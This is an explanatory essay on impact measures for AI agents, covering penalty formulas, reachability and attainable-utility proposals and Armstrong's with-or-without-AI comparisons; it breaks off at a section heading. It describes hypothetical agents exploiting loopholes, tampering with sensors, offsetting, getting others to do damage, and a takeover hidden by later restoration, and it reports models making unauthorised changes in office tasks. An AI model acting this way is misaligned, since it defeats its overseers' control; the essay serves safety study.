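# Requirements for Impact Measures in AI Agents, and Whether They Can Be Checked

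## What an impact measure is and what it is for

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI agent's action or plan changes the world compared with a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, whether it steers a robot or edits a calendar. Designers can subtract the number from the agent's score so that the agent picks a way of doing its job that disturbs little else. Formal proposals date from the mid-2010s. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can define impact without a detailed account of what people value, and about how to test a measure before the agent it restrains becomes powerful.

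### Goals that leave things out

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designer can add a penalty for that, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage. A reward that depends on one feature of a large environment does not change when other features are damaged, so the robot has reason to damage them for even a tiny gain on the task. Changes that the task did not call for are known as side effects. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

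The other example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, treats the broom as a program that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. One fault, which the robot shares, is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains a second, less obvious fault. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Flooding the workshop adds nothing to this score, but the broom still has a reason to keep adding water. It maximises its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full enough, and that probability never quite reaches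 1 because the broom's camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt. One more bucket raises the probability slightly, and so does a second broom to carry more buckets.

The broom could be designed to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and then stop. This would keep it from working endlessly, but it could still flood the whole workshop, because a plan that does so can also meet the 95% threshold.

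AI agents already show a mild form of the problem in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the error is to also comment on a linked internal ticket. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right move was to ask a question and the goal automatically counted as met. The benchmark checks each change against a list of permitted changes written for that task and ignores how serious the change is. An impact measure would have to work without such a list and also weigh the damage.

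### States, actions, rewards and values

Most proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, including details such as where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* moves the world to a new state, and chance sometimes affects which one. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

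In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. They also assume a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

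The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. The *value* of an action is the sum the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A step towards the goal may cost a point at once and still have a high value, because of where it leads. The same calculation works for any reward function, including one the agent is not pursuing, and some impact measures depend on this.

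### Task reward minus impact

In its general form, the agent's reward becomes

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d, the deviation measure, measures the distance between the two states, and λ, the penalty strength, sets how heavily that distance weighs against the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that this form covers most proposals in the literature, though papers use different letters for λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on one such penalty, but replaces the fixed λ with one that is recalibrated as the agent runs.

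Lindner and colleagues split the reward a designer would ideally write into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers can usually specify the task part, since the task is why they built the agent, but they make mistakes in the environment part because it has to cover everything else that could happen. A penalty on large changes can help by serving as a rough substitute for the environment part. It assumes that the surroundings already suit the people in them. That assumption fails in a burning building, where an agent penalized for every change would be penalized for putting the fire out.

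A penalty lets an agent make a necessary change if the reward is large enough, whereas an outright ban on changes does not. Krakovna and colleagues object to such a ban using the example of making an omelette. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop the agent from ever breaking an egg, however much its owner wanted the omelette.

A small example shows how λ works. A robot must cross a room in which a vase stands on the shortest path, a layout that *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses as a test. The scoring comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments on a grid. The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, with a limit of 100 steps. The short path takes five steps and breaks the vase. The detour takes seven and only scuffs the carpet. We assign an impact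 of 1 to the short path and 0.1 to the detour, apply the impact penalty once at the end, and ignore discounting.

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 | Total, λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path, vase broken | 45 | 1 | **44** | 42 | −1,955 |
| Detour, carpet scuffed | 43 | 0.1 | 42.9 | **42.7** | −157 |
| Stand still for 100 steps | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | **−100** |

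At λ = 1, the robot breaks the vase because the two points it saves exceed the penalty. For any λ between about 2.2 and 1,430, such as λ = 3, it goes around the vase. At λ = 2,000, the penalty for even scuffing the carpet is too large, so the robot stands still until time runs out.

The task rewards of 45 and 43 come from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses a grid by Leike and colleagues with a box instead of the vase. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent cannot retrieve it. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for this, so the direct route is worth 35 and the detour 43. An agent that sees only the task reward therefore has an incentive to take the direct route, even though it is worse.

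The table shows a wide range of workable λ because of the numbers chosen, especially how much the agent loses by standing still. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses grids where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Under its measure, ending the run has an impact of exactly 1, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and with any λ above 1 it never finishes. Finding a workable λ is harder for an agent too dangerous to experiment on.

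The agent spares the vase but breaks the eggs because of the alternatives open to it, not because the formula marks one as a side effect and the other as part of the job. Going round the vase loses the agent two points, so a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. But it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. If the omelette also brings in 45 points and each of three eggs counts as an impact of 1, then at λ = 3 the agent still ends up with 36, far better than the −100 for doing nothing.

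### A ceiling on the reward, none on the penalty

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) adds that the formula's task reward should have an upper limit that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, while the penalty should have no limit. The paper argues that an agent with an unlimited task reward could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain.

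In their example, an AI makes paperclips. If each clip earns a point and doing nothing has zero reward and zero impact, a plan that strips the planet to make 10¹⁵ clips scores higher than doing nothing as long as λ times its impact is below 10¹⁵. If the task reward is capped at 1, the agent will prefer a plan to doing nothing only if the plan's expected impact is less than 1/λ. With λ = 100, the agent will never choose a plan whose expected impact is above 0.01.

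The maximum reward also has to be easy to reach. If the reward kept rising until the agent had made a trillion paperclips, a low-impact plan to make a thousand would earn a billionth of the maximum, and getting nearly all of the reward would require plans that upend the world. Capping the penalty would be harmful, because once a plan reached the cap, further destruction would not increase the penalty.

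Because the broom's reward has a ceiling, a small penalty can stop it. When the cauldron is full with probability 0.999, any number of extra buckets can add at most 0.001 to the expected reward. The broom stops as soon as λ times the impact of another bucket on the workshop floor exceeds that. But all these limits are in the measure's own units, so the broom will still flood the room if the measure gives a flood a small number.

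### The parts every measure needs

An agent needs three things to calculate the penalty, which are something to compare the world with, a way to turn the difference into a number, and a forecast of what its action will do. Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the subject along these lines in *Low-impact agency*, and each part has its own problems.

An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent would then resist every change, including those that nature and other people bring about. Krakovna and colleagues built a test for this, set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. Measured against the starting state, a customer eating a dish is an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. This is called interference. The usual alternative baseline is inaction, meaning the world as it would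 be if the agent had done nothing or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. But doing nothing can be harmful. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that does nothing while driving a car on a highway.

The deviation measure has to ignore almost every physical change, because any movement rearranges atoms and the differences compound over time until the whole future is different. What it counts as a change therefore depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the description. Simple measures can also misjudge the size of an impact. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if a measure checks only whether the agent could still get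 back to the baseline, breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful measure depends on which changes people care about, though others hope to avoid that dependence.

An impact measure also depends on the agent's predictive model, because the agent has to choose before it sees the results. It must forecast both what follows if it acts and what follows if it does not. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that this should still count as low impact, since many other small things could have tipped the election, and so they look at changes that someone could predict beforehand. This is reasonable in the breakfast case, but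 it makes the penalty depend on how well the agent forecasts. An agent is not penalized for harm it cannot foresee, while a very strong forecaster may predict large consequences from every action available to it. Lindner and colleagues expect such a forecaster to be more prone to doing nothing at all. The same formula can therefore restrain an agent quite differently after its forecasts improve.

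### Four uses, and what each would have to pass

People who argue about whether impact measures work often have different jobs in mind for them, and the jobs call for different tests.

An impact measure can act as a regulariser, a term that keeps a statistical model from giving extreme answers on thin evidence. For example, while an AI is still learning what people value, the penalty might limit it to laundry and dishes. The penalty then fades as evidence builds up, until the AI is allowed to run a company. Turner and colleagues similarly interpret λ as loosely expressing how far the designer suspects the stated reward is wrong. A regulariser can be somewhat inaccurate, because the AI relies mainly on its learned values to behave well. Its designers need to check that the penalty fades no faster than the evidence justifies.

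Or the penalty might apply only during training and testing, when a partly trained system may have goals that nobody intended, and be removed before release. The measure would then need to work only in the test environment, but it would have to work for a system whose goals are unknown. Developers would also need a way to attach it to whatever goals training has produced inside the model, and it is hard to picture in detail how they would do that.

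Work on impact may also help clarify ideas, even if no agent ever runs an impact penalty. Impact can mean a difference between two states of the world, or a difference in what someone is able to achieve. This distinction helps describe a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects but leaves most of the physical world unchanged. A definition used this way needs to draw the right distinctions, which it can do without producing reliable numbers.

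The most demanding use of an impact measure is to limit the influence of a capable AI that has one bounded job. Naiff and Goel illustrate it with a problem from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The job is far beyond present technology, so the AI must be powerful, and the impact measure has to ensure that it does nothing else. The measure must hold at the agent's full ability, against plans its designers never thought of, while still letting the agent complete the task. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote with this case in mind. They want the penalty to keep even an AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world extensively, so the goal offers no protection if the measure has a gap.

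## The case for a value-free measure and the requirements set for it

The main reason to hope for a value-free measure is that "big change" looks like a much simpler idea than "bad change". An agent that has to recognise bad changes must know what people care about, for example that they mind losing a wedding photograph more than a newspaper, or that they want eggs broken for cooking but don't want a vase broken. Nobody has managed to write down a complete list of these preferences. Recognising a big change may only require knowledge of how the world works, which a capable agent has to learn anyway to do its job.

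The difference matters most when an agent gains new abilities. A list of forbidden harms covers only those its designers thought of, and a cleaning robot that learns some chemistry may be able to cause others. A general rule to change little would apply to the new options too. Krakovna, interviewed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), described work on side effects as a minimal kind of value alignment, in which the agent may not do exactly what people want but at least avoids catastrophes such as turning everything into paperclips.

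### An upper bound on harm

In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains why a measure that ignores values might still protect what people value. Nobody can write down a formula for "impact on everything people care about", but that impact cannot be larger than the impact on everything. If designers can measure the total impact and keep it small, the impact on what people care about stays small too. "Everything" here means roughly all processes worth modelling on a large scale, so single atoms are not counted.

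Suppose a house contains 1,000 objects and the owner treasures 40 of them, but has not told the cleaning robot which. If the robot may disturb at most three objects, it will disturb at most three of the treasured ones, even without knowing what the owner values. One drawback is that the same limit stops it from clearing away a hundred old newspapers. A more serious problem is that one of the three objects could be the owner's insulin, which counts the same as a newspaper. The limit therefore protects people only if any change that could seriously harm them also gets a high number on the value-free scale.

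Yudkowsky also asks the reader to imagine aliens, with minds quite unlike ours, working on the same problem. It seems easy to imagine them arriving at a measure that we would also call safe, which suggests that noticing big effects doesn't depend on human values. This is weak evidence, because nobody has produced such a measure and it is easy to imagine things that turn out not to exist. But it does illustrate that supporters think impact is more like temperature than good taste, so different investigators would define it in much the same way.

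### Missed harms and false alarms

Yudkowsky defines a safe impact measure by two requirements. The measure must capture every change to anything a person might care about, with no odd cases where a "low-impact" action destroys a lot of value. It must also not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, the first by rating every action as a disaster and the second by rating every action as harmless.

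Simple physical measures raise false alarms by rating harmless actions as high-impact. Counting the particles an action influences fails because every action influences practically everything. A one-gram object on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and every sneeze has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies. Adding up how far the particles move is no better, since small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather, and a harmless action can end up moving many particles a long way.

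If such a measure gives both of the robot's routes in the earlier example an impact of 1 and standing still an impact of 0, the totals are 45 − λ for the short path, 43 − λ for the detour and −100 for standing still. The short path beats the detour at every λ, so no setting makes the robot go round the vase. Once λ passes 145, the robot stands still.

Some uses also need an exemption. Yudkowsky's list includes an "oracle", an AI that answers questions and otherwise leaves the world outside its box alone. Its answers are supposed to affect people, so the measure has to exempt that channel without also exempting others, such as a radio signal the AI has found a way to send.

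### Control of every particle

A capable agent will look for plans that achieve its goal and still get a low impact score. If the measure blocks one plan, the next best may be a similar plan that the definition fails to penalize. To test for such failures, Yudkowsky imagines that the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. The measure passes if, even then, any action that people would intuitively say has a large influence on the future would get a high impact score.

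Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, applies the same test, known as the Omni Test, to advanced AI in general. He argues that if a program would cause harm once it had enough knowledge and power, then people are safe only because it is weak, and its designers should have written a different program.

Some measures fail even for agents that are far from omnipotent. Turner once thought of impact as change in what objects are, such as a vase becoming a heap of shards. By that measure, locking someone in a room would have no impact, because it doesn't turn any object into another.

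The Omni Test detects only missed harms, so an agent can pass it by being useless. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, applied it to attainable utility preservation, a measure that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The measure scales penalties by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. An omnipotent agent can reverse anything, so the reference action has zero impact, and a special rule for that case makes the penalty for every action larger than any possible gain. The agent therefore passes by doing nothing. Turner calls this result trivial and turns to a less extreme case, an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Turner expects this agent to have roughly the same impact budget as before, though it might make several times as many paperclips within that budget.

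### Turner's sixteen requirements

In 2018 Turner also listed 16 requirements for a measure that would be safe to use with arbitrarily powerful agents. The list breaks the goal of a value-free measure into separate conditions that people can debate.

**Independence.** The measure should work with any goal and trade impact against success smoothly, because outright bans are too rigid. It should also be value-free, for two reasons Turner gives. First, people want an impact measure in case an AI fails to learn their values, and a measure that relies on learned values would fail in that same case. Second, if a value-based measure could reliably tell good changes from bad, designers could have the agent pursue the good ones and would not need a penalty.

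The measure should also not depend on how the agent represents the world. The same act with the same results should get about the same number whether the agent thinks in terms of furniture or molecules. Otherwise, the limits on the agent could change whenever it learned more physics. Finally, the measure should work in any environment that a computer could simulate, without penalties tailored to one test grid. Turner's idea here is close to Yudkowsky's, that aliens, or even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life (a simple grid simulation), would agree with us about what impact is.

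The idea behind the measure should be crisp and universal enough to "click", and the design should contain no hacks, such as a hard-coded belief that the agent shouldn't stop people from pressing its off switch. If a design that makes sense does fail, Turner expects it to fail more gracefully.

**Size and irreversibility.** The penalty should be proportional to how large an impact is and to how hard it is to undo. Otherwise, an agent could be penalized no more for enormous damage than for slight damage, and no more for demolishing a wall than for moving a chair, which is easy to undo. Turner holds that the two conditions are equivalent under attainable utility preservation. This makes some sense, since a change that is easy to undo leaves an agent about as able to do other things as before.

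**Shutdown and correction.** The measure should never make an agent less willing to accept correction, since designers who set the wrong goal need to be able to change it. It should also penalise plans that would do great damage if someone switched the agent off halfway. Turner's example is juggling bombs, which has little impact only while the juggler keeps going. Such plans make it hard to stop the agent, and they go badly wrong if a single step fails. In one of Turner's grid tests, an agent must reach its goal without running over a dog. The measure is based on what would happen if the agent stopped after each step. Stopping in the dog's path would be bad, so the agent doesn't enter the path until near the end of its plan.

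The measure should have no loopholes. It should not reward offsetting, because an agent that cancels its own results has not done its job. It should also not encourage interference, which Turner calls clinginess, or the opposite fault, scapegoating, in which an agent gets other people to do damage for it, such as breaking vases.

The agent should also expect to judge outcomes later as it judges them now. Turner compares an agent that doesn't to a person who wakes up tired, resolves to go to bed early and then stays up late. Such an agent might try to get round a penalty its later self will apply. For a similar reason, building a high-impact successor should incur the same penalty as having the impact itself. The last requirement in this group is robustness, meaning that the measure penalises anything with a large objective impact. Nobody should have to list every possible trick before trusting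 the measure, because a list of known tricks would have the same weakness as a list of known harms.

**Predictability.** Before they switch the agent on, designers should be able to know with high confidence the most impact the measure will allow. A measure could rank every plan correctly and still have its limit set at a level that permits a disaster. Turner suggests starting with a tiny allowance and raising it only until the agent becomes useful. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this would tempt greedy people to keep raising it. Turner agrees, but sees no value-free way to automatically find the lowest level that is both safe and workable. So even with a value-free measure, someone has to judge how much impact is acceptable.

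**Computability.** Finally, a computer should be able to calculate the measure, or a sensible approximation of it, using a reasonable amount of time and memory. Otherwise nobody could use it on a real agent.

Turner ticks all 16 items for attainable utility preservation, where a tick can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Turner ticks computability but admits to not yet knowing how to make the measure practical while keeping its other properties.

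### The four requirements of Krakovna and colleagues

A few months earlier, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) had set out a shorter list of four requirements, each with a small example, in the first version of their paper, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*.

| Requirement | Example | Closest item on Turner's list |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise effects if and only if the task does not need them | Spare the vase, but break eggs for the omelette | None |
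| Penalise what the agent causes, not what would happen anyway | Let the customer eat the sushi | No interference or scapegoating |
| Penalise irreversible effects more than reversible ones | Don't put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt | Sensitivity to irreversibility |
| Make the penalty grow as irreversible effects add up | Breaking a second vase costs extra | Sensitivity to size |

The third requirement concerns one kind of offsetting. Suppose an agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. If the measure is simply the distance between the actual state and the state under inaction, the agent gets the same penalty for saving this vase as for smashing a safe one, because the distance between "whole" and "broken" is the same in both directions. Its best plan is then to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that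 it breaks as it would have under inaction. A measure based on what the agent can still bring about treats the two cases differently, because only smashing a vase is irreversible.

The fourth requirement is that a measure keep penalizing breakages after the first one. A measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline fails this requirement, because once the first breakage rules out a return, later ones add no penalty. The problem is worst when the task itself requires an irreversible act. An agent that has to break an egg could then break anything else in the kitchen without further penalty. On AXRP, Krakovna added that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box pushed against a wall can still slide along it, whereas a box in a corner is stuck for good.

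These requirements have a practical advantage over Turner's, because researchers can build the examples as grids and watch what an agent does. But the results can be misleading. An agent penalised for losing the ability to return to the starting state would be expected to interfere with the sushi, yet in Krakovna and colleagues' grid it leaves the dish alone. This good behaviour is an accident of the grid's design. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, nothing the agent does in that grid can restore the starting state, so the penalty is the same whatever happens to the sushi.

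### Turner's objections to "effects" and "necessary"

Turner's list is about an overall amount of impact, while Krakovna and colleagues write about particular effects. Turner doubts that an agent could pick out separate effects in any robust, value-free way. The number of effects depends on how the observer divides up the world. If a robot slams a door, one observer may list only a closed door, while another may also list a loud noise and a baby who is now awake.

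The designer of an impact measure based on effects also has to choose whose effects count. If the measure penalizes the agent for effects that other people produce, the agent has a reason to stop those people. If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to let others do damage for it. Turner had concluded that any penalty based on the state of the world involves this choice, and that making it requires a value judgement.

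The other objection is to the word "necessary" in the first requirement. The agent can cross the room without breaking the vase, but it must break it to earn 45 points instead of 43, and points are all it has been given to pursue. By that standard, even the enchanted broom's thousandth bucket is necessary, since it makes a full cauldron very slightly more likely. Someone has to decide how many points are worth giving up to avoid an effect. In Krakovna and colleagues' method, the choice of λ settles this by setting the balance between reward and penalty.

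Turner is right that a designer can't learn how to build a measure from this requirement. But it does describe what people want from the finished agent, which most of Turner's items do not. Turner left it out, expecting its benefits to follow from the rest of the list. Krakovna kept the idea and, on AXRP three years later, still defined a side effect as an impact that the agent's objective doesn't require.

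### Requirements that conflict or stay vague

The ban on offsetting is the least settled item on Turner's list. An agent could get around a simple ban by first building a device that puts the rescued vase back on the belt at the press of a button. Penalising every movement separately would catch this, but Turner worries that it would also rule out ordinary tasks such as building a self-driving car to take Bob to work.

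People sometimes also want an agent to offset its effects. If an agent's plan for cooling a data centre would change the composition of the atmosphere, and a few cheap machines could change it back, most people would want the machines. But if an agent cures cancer, they would not want it to kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Both kinds of offsetting bring the world back towards the baseline, and it is hard to distinguish them without saying that one is good and the other terrible. Turner admits that the boundary between them looks value-laden.

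Turner proposes to solve this by penalising any action that doesn't help the agent with its own goal. This would rule out the killings, which do nothing to cure cancer. It would apparently also rule out the clean-up machines, which do nothing to cool the data centre. Turner responds to such cases by saying that a low-impact agent shouldn't make a mess that needs cleaning up. That may be so, but the measure would then also have to prevent every such mess in advance.

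Safety under shutdown can conflict with useful work. An appendectomy can leave a patient little changed, but a surgeon who stops halfway may kill them. A measure that scores the plan by its worst stopping point would rule out the operation. Turner lists plans with high-impact beginnings and low-impact endings as an open problem.

Other items are too vague to test. An early objection to the list was that nobody knew how to state the items precisely enough to check a proposal against them. Turner replied that most should be obvious from a measure's design or open to proof, but granted that two, the "click" and computability with reasonable resources, are subjective. The problem with sensitivity to size is less obvious. The penalty must be proportional to the size of the impact, but the measure is supposed to define that size. The requirement is meaningful only if people bring their own sense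 of which impacts are large, and that sense may come partly from their values.

The list also omits the second half of Yudkowsky's definition, since no item requires that the agent be able to get anything done. A penalty that made every agent do nothing would meet most of the list.

### What replaced the list

Turner soon lost confidence in the list and in July 2020 added a note withdrawing it as a way of grading measures. Turner explained that people arguing about a requirement were really arguing about whether it would lead to good results, and that each probably had a different purpose for impact measures in mind. Turner wanted to settle the purpose first. Designers start with an imperfect goal and correct it as they go, and this can fail permanently in two ways. The agent may change the world so much that even a corrected agent could no longer give people what they want, or it may gain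 so much power that nobody can correct it.

The note refers readers to *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays that Turner completed in February 2020. Turner first asks why some things seem like big deals to people, then why capable AIs would tend to affect us catastrophically, and finally how to build agents without that tendency. Turner's answer to the first question is that people feel an impact when something changes their ability to get what they want. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of the essays, Turner complains that almost all earlier writing overlooked this ability and treated impact as disruption of the agent's surroundings. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would be a vast physical change, but it would not affect what anyone can do.

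This definition makes impact depend on values, because what people want determines what counts as a loss. Turner keeps part of the value-free idea by separating impacts that matter only to agents with particular goals from those that matter to nearly all agents. Turning every pebble to obsidian would matter greatly to a robot whose only goal is to hoard pebbles, but little to most people. An asteroid striking the Earth would be a disaster for both the robot and the people living there, because they could pursue little of anything afterwards. A measure that tracked only losses of the second kind would not require information about what particular agents want.

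The support for this account is introspective. Turner put 95% confidence in it as a description of how people feel impact, and reported in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory* that the intuitions had come across to the 20 or so people who saw the first part early. A commenter there offered the counterexample of a distant alien planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out. Its destruction would change nobody else's prospects, but it still felt like a big deal to the commenter. In reply, Turner reported feeling only as if learning a new fact.

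The series replaces the 16 requirements with three, which Turner credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The measure should be easy to specify, assign high impact to catastrophic plans and assign low impact to reasonable ones. The last two restore both parts of Yudkowsky's definition, including the requirement that some useful plan pass. Being value-free is no longer itself a requirement, though a measure that needed a full account of human values would not be easy to specify. When a reader asked whether the three requirements fully specify a good measure, Turner said only that most measures with these properties would probably be good.

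## Proposals that compare the world with and without the AI

Value-free formulas for impact are older than the lists of requirements. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted some of the earliest in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) and asked for help with them. Armstrong and Levinstein developed them into a paper three years later. Armstrong started from the idea that if a superintelligent AI has the goal of filling the universe with paperclips, that goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future, far more important than who wins the next election. But if an AI has little impact, the world should look much the same with or without it. So the AI should predict the future twice, once with itself running and once without, and the penalty should measure the difference between the two predictions.

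### A switch that might fail

To make the second prediction, the AI needs a definite event that would have kept it from running. Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare P(event | on), the probability of an event given that the signal got through, with P(event | off), the probability given that it was blocked. The AI can estimate P(event | off) even if the signal is blocked only once in a billion tries, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

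The failure that keeps the AI off has to be random. In the comments on the 2012 post, Armstrong imagines leaving the switch to a politician who has promised to turn the AI on. If the politician broke that promise, it might be a sign of a brain tumour, and the "off" world would then differ from the "on" world for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The AI also sits in a sealed room so that people can't see whether it is running. If they could, that knowledge alone would make the world with the AI different from the world without it. The penalty, rather than the room, is supposed to contain the AI.

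### Billions of coarse variables

The AI can't simply compare the probability of each possible world, described down to the last atom. Every such world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds by a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every measurement count as the same. If V stands for one complete set of readings, the penalty is

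R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

Suppose there are two measurements, each either high or low, which makes four possible sets of readings. Without the AI, each set has a probability of 25%. If a quiet AI shifts one of them to 25.1% and another to 24.9%, R is 0.001. If an AI takes over and forces both readings high with 97% probability, R is 0.72. R cannot exceed 1, however large the effect.

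Because V combines all the readings, two worlds that differ in a single reading count as different. Armstrong wanted this so that an AI couldn't hide one large disturbance among a million normal readings. He hoped that with millions or billions of measurements, an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Designers must leave out measurements that depend directly on the AI, such as its own electricity use. They could include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share were too small to notice.

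The measurements don't need precise definitions. "Closing prices in Shanghai" can mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even if that wire would carry something else in a world without a stock exchange. Commenters in 2012 objected that the AI might tamper with the sensors, or with its own beliefs about them, to keep the readings normal while the world changed. Armstrong accepted that the AI would need a decent picture of the physical world, but thought it much easier to define iron or the Earth's atmosphere in terms of physics than to define love.

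Another commenter distrusted the large number of constraints because a system too complicated to have obvious flaws can still have hidden ones. This commenter guessed that an opponent much cleverer than the designers would have about a 1% chance of finding a loophole on each attempt. If so, one attempt every three days would give the opponent roughly a 70% chance of finding one within a year. A measure meant for a capable AI has to survive many such attempts.

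### How much it matters that the AI was on

Another way to measure impact is to work out how useful it would be to learn that the AI had been running. Armstrong's 2012 post compares two pieces of information: the name of the next US president, and the discovery that a complicated combination of lights and sounds can take control of a human mind. The president's name matters more in a year without a powerful AI, but if an AI tries to take over that year, the weakness in human minds matters more, because the AI can exploit it and nobody will survive until the election. An AI with little impact should not change the relative importance of such facts.

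The formula in the later paper uses utility functions, which are rules that give each possible world a score. It takes a large set of these functions, each written u′, and a large set of facts about the world:

R = the largest value, over all u′ and all selections S of facts, of |E(u′ | S, on) − E(u′ | S, off)|

Here E(u′ | S, on) is the expected score under u′, given the facts in S and that the AI was on. Suppose one function counts living people in billions, and the AI plans to do harm only if the world's power stations share a certain software flaw, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If the flaw exists, the plan would cut the population from 9 billion to 2 billion. Without this fact in S, the expected population falls by only 0.007 billion, but once S includes it, the difference is 7 billion. The formula takes the larger number, so the AI can't lower its measured impact by making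 a disaster depend on an unlikely condition.

The set of functions should include something close to what people care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a superintelligence might pick it. Designers would add many other functions to cover gaps, and leave out any that directly score whether the AI is on. They would also have to put the functions on a common scale, because the formula doesn't do this. Multiplying a function by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but makes its contribution to R 1,000 times as large.

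This measure is less value-free than the coarse variables, because it reliably protects people only if their values are somewhere in the set. But nobody has to know which member is right.

### What a later observer could detect

A person who lived in 19th-century London and of whom no trace remains probably had very little impact. Armstrong first based a measure on this idea in *Reduced impact AI* (2013). The measure uses a hypothetical observer with practically unlimited computing power, who examines the world 50 years from now and tries to tell whether the AI ever ran. Nobody has to build this observer, because the AI only estimates what it would conclude.

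An observer who saw everything might always find some trace of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give the observer a random fraction ρ of the data, and look for the smallest ρ at which the evidence is likely to show, by odds of more than 10 to 1, whether the AI ran. Suppose that each trace is twice as likely to exist if the AI ran. Three traces favour the AI having run by 8 to 1 and four by 16 to 1, so the observer needs four. The observer would need about 0.0004% of the data if an AI that took over left a million traces, but about 80% if a careful AI left only five.

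The paper uses this fraction itself as R, which gets the penalty backwards because the careful AI would have the larger R. Something like 1/ρ would work better, since it is 250,000 for the takeover and 1.25 for the careful AI.

A reader of the 2013 post suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate human society, including people with false memories, and catch up with light that had left the Earth more than a year earlier. Designers could also have the observer examine a range of dates, so that a brief return to normal wouldn't be enough.

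A more basic problem is that an effect can matter without being detectable. Armstrong mentions that this kind of AI could make people's deaths more pleasant in ways nobody could later discover. By the same reasoning, it could make deaths more painful.

### Comparing the shapes of two distributions

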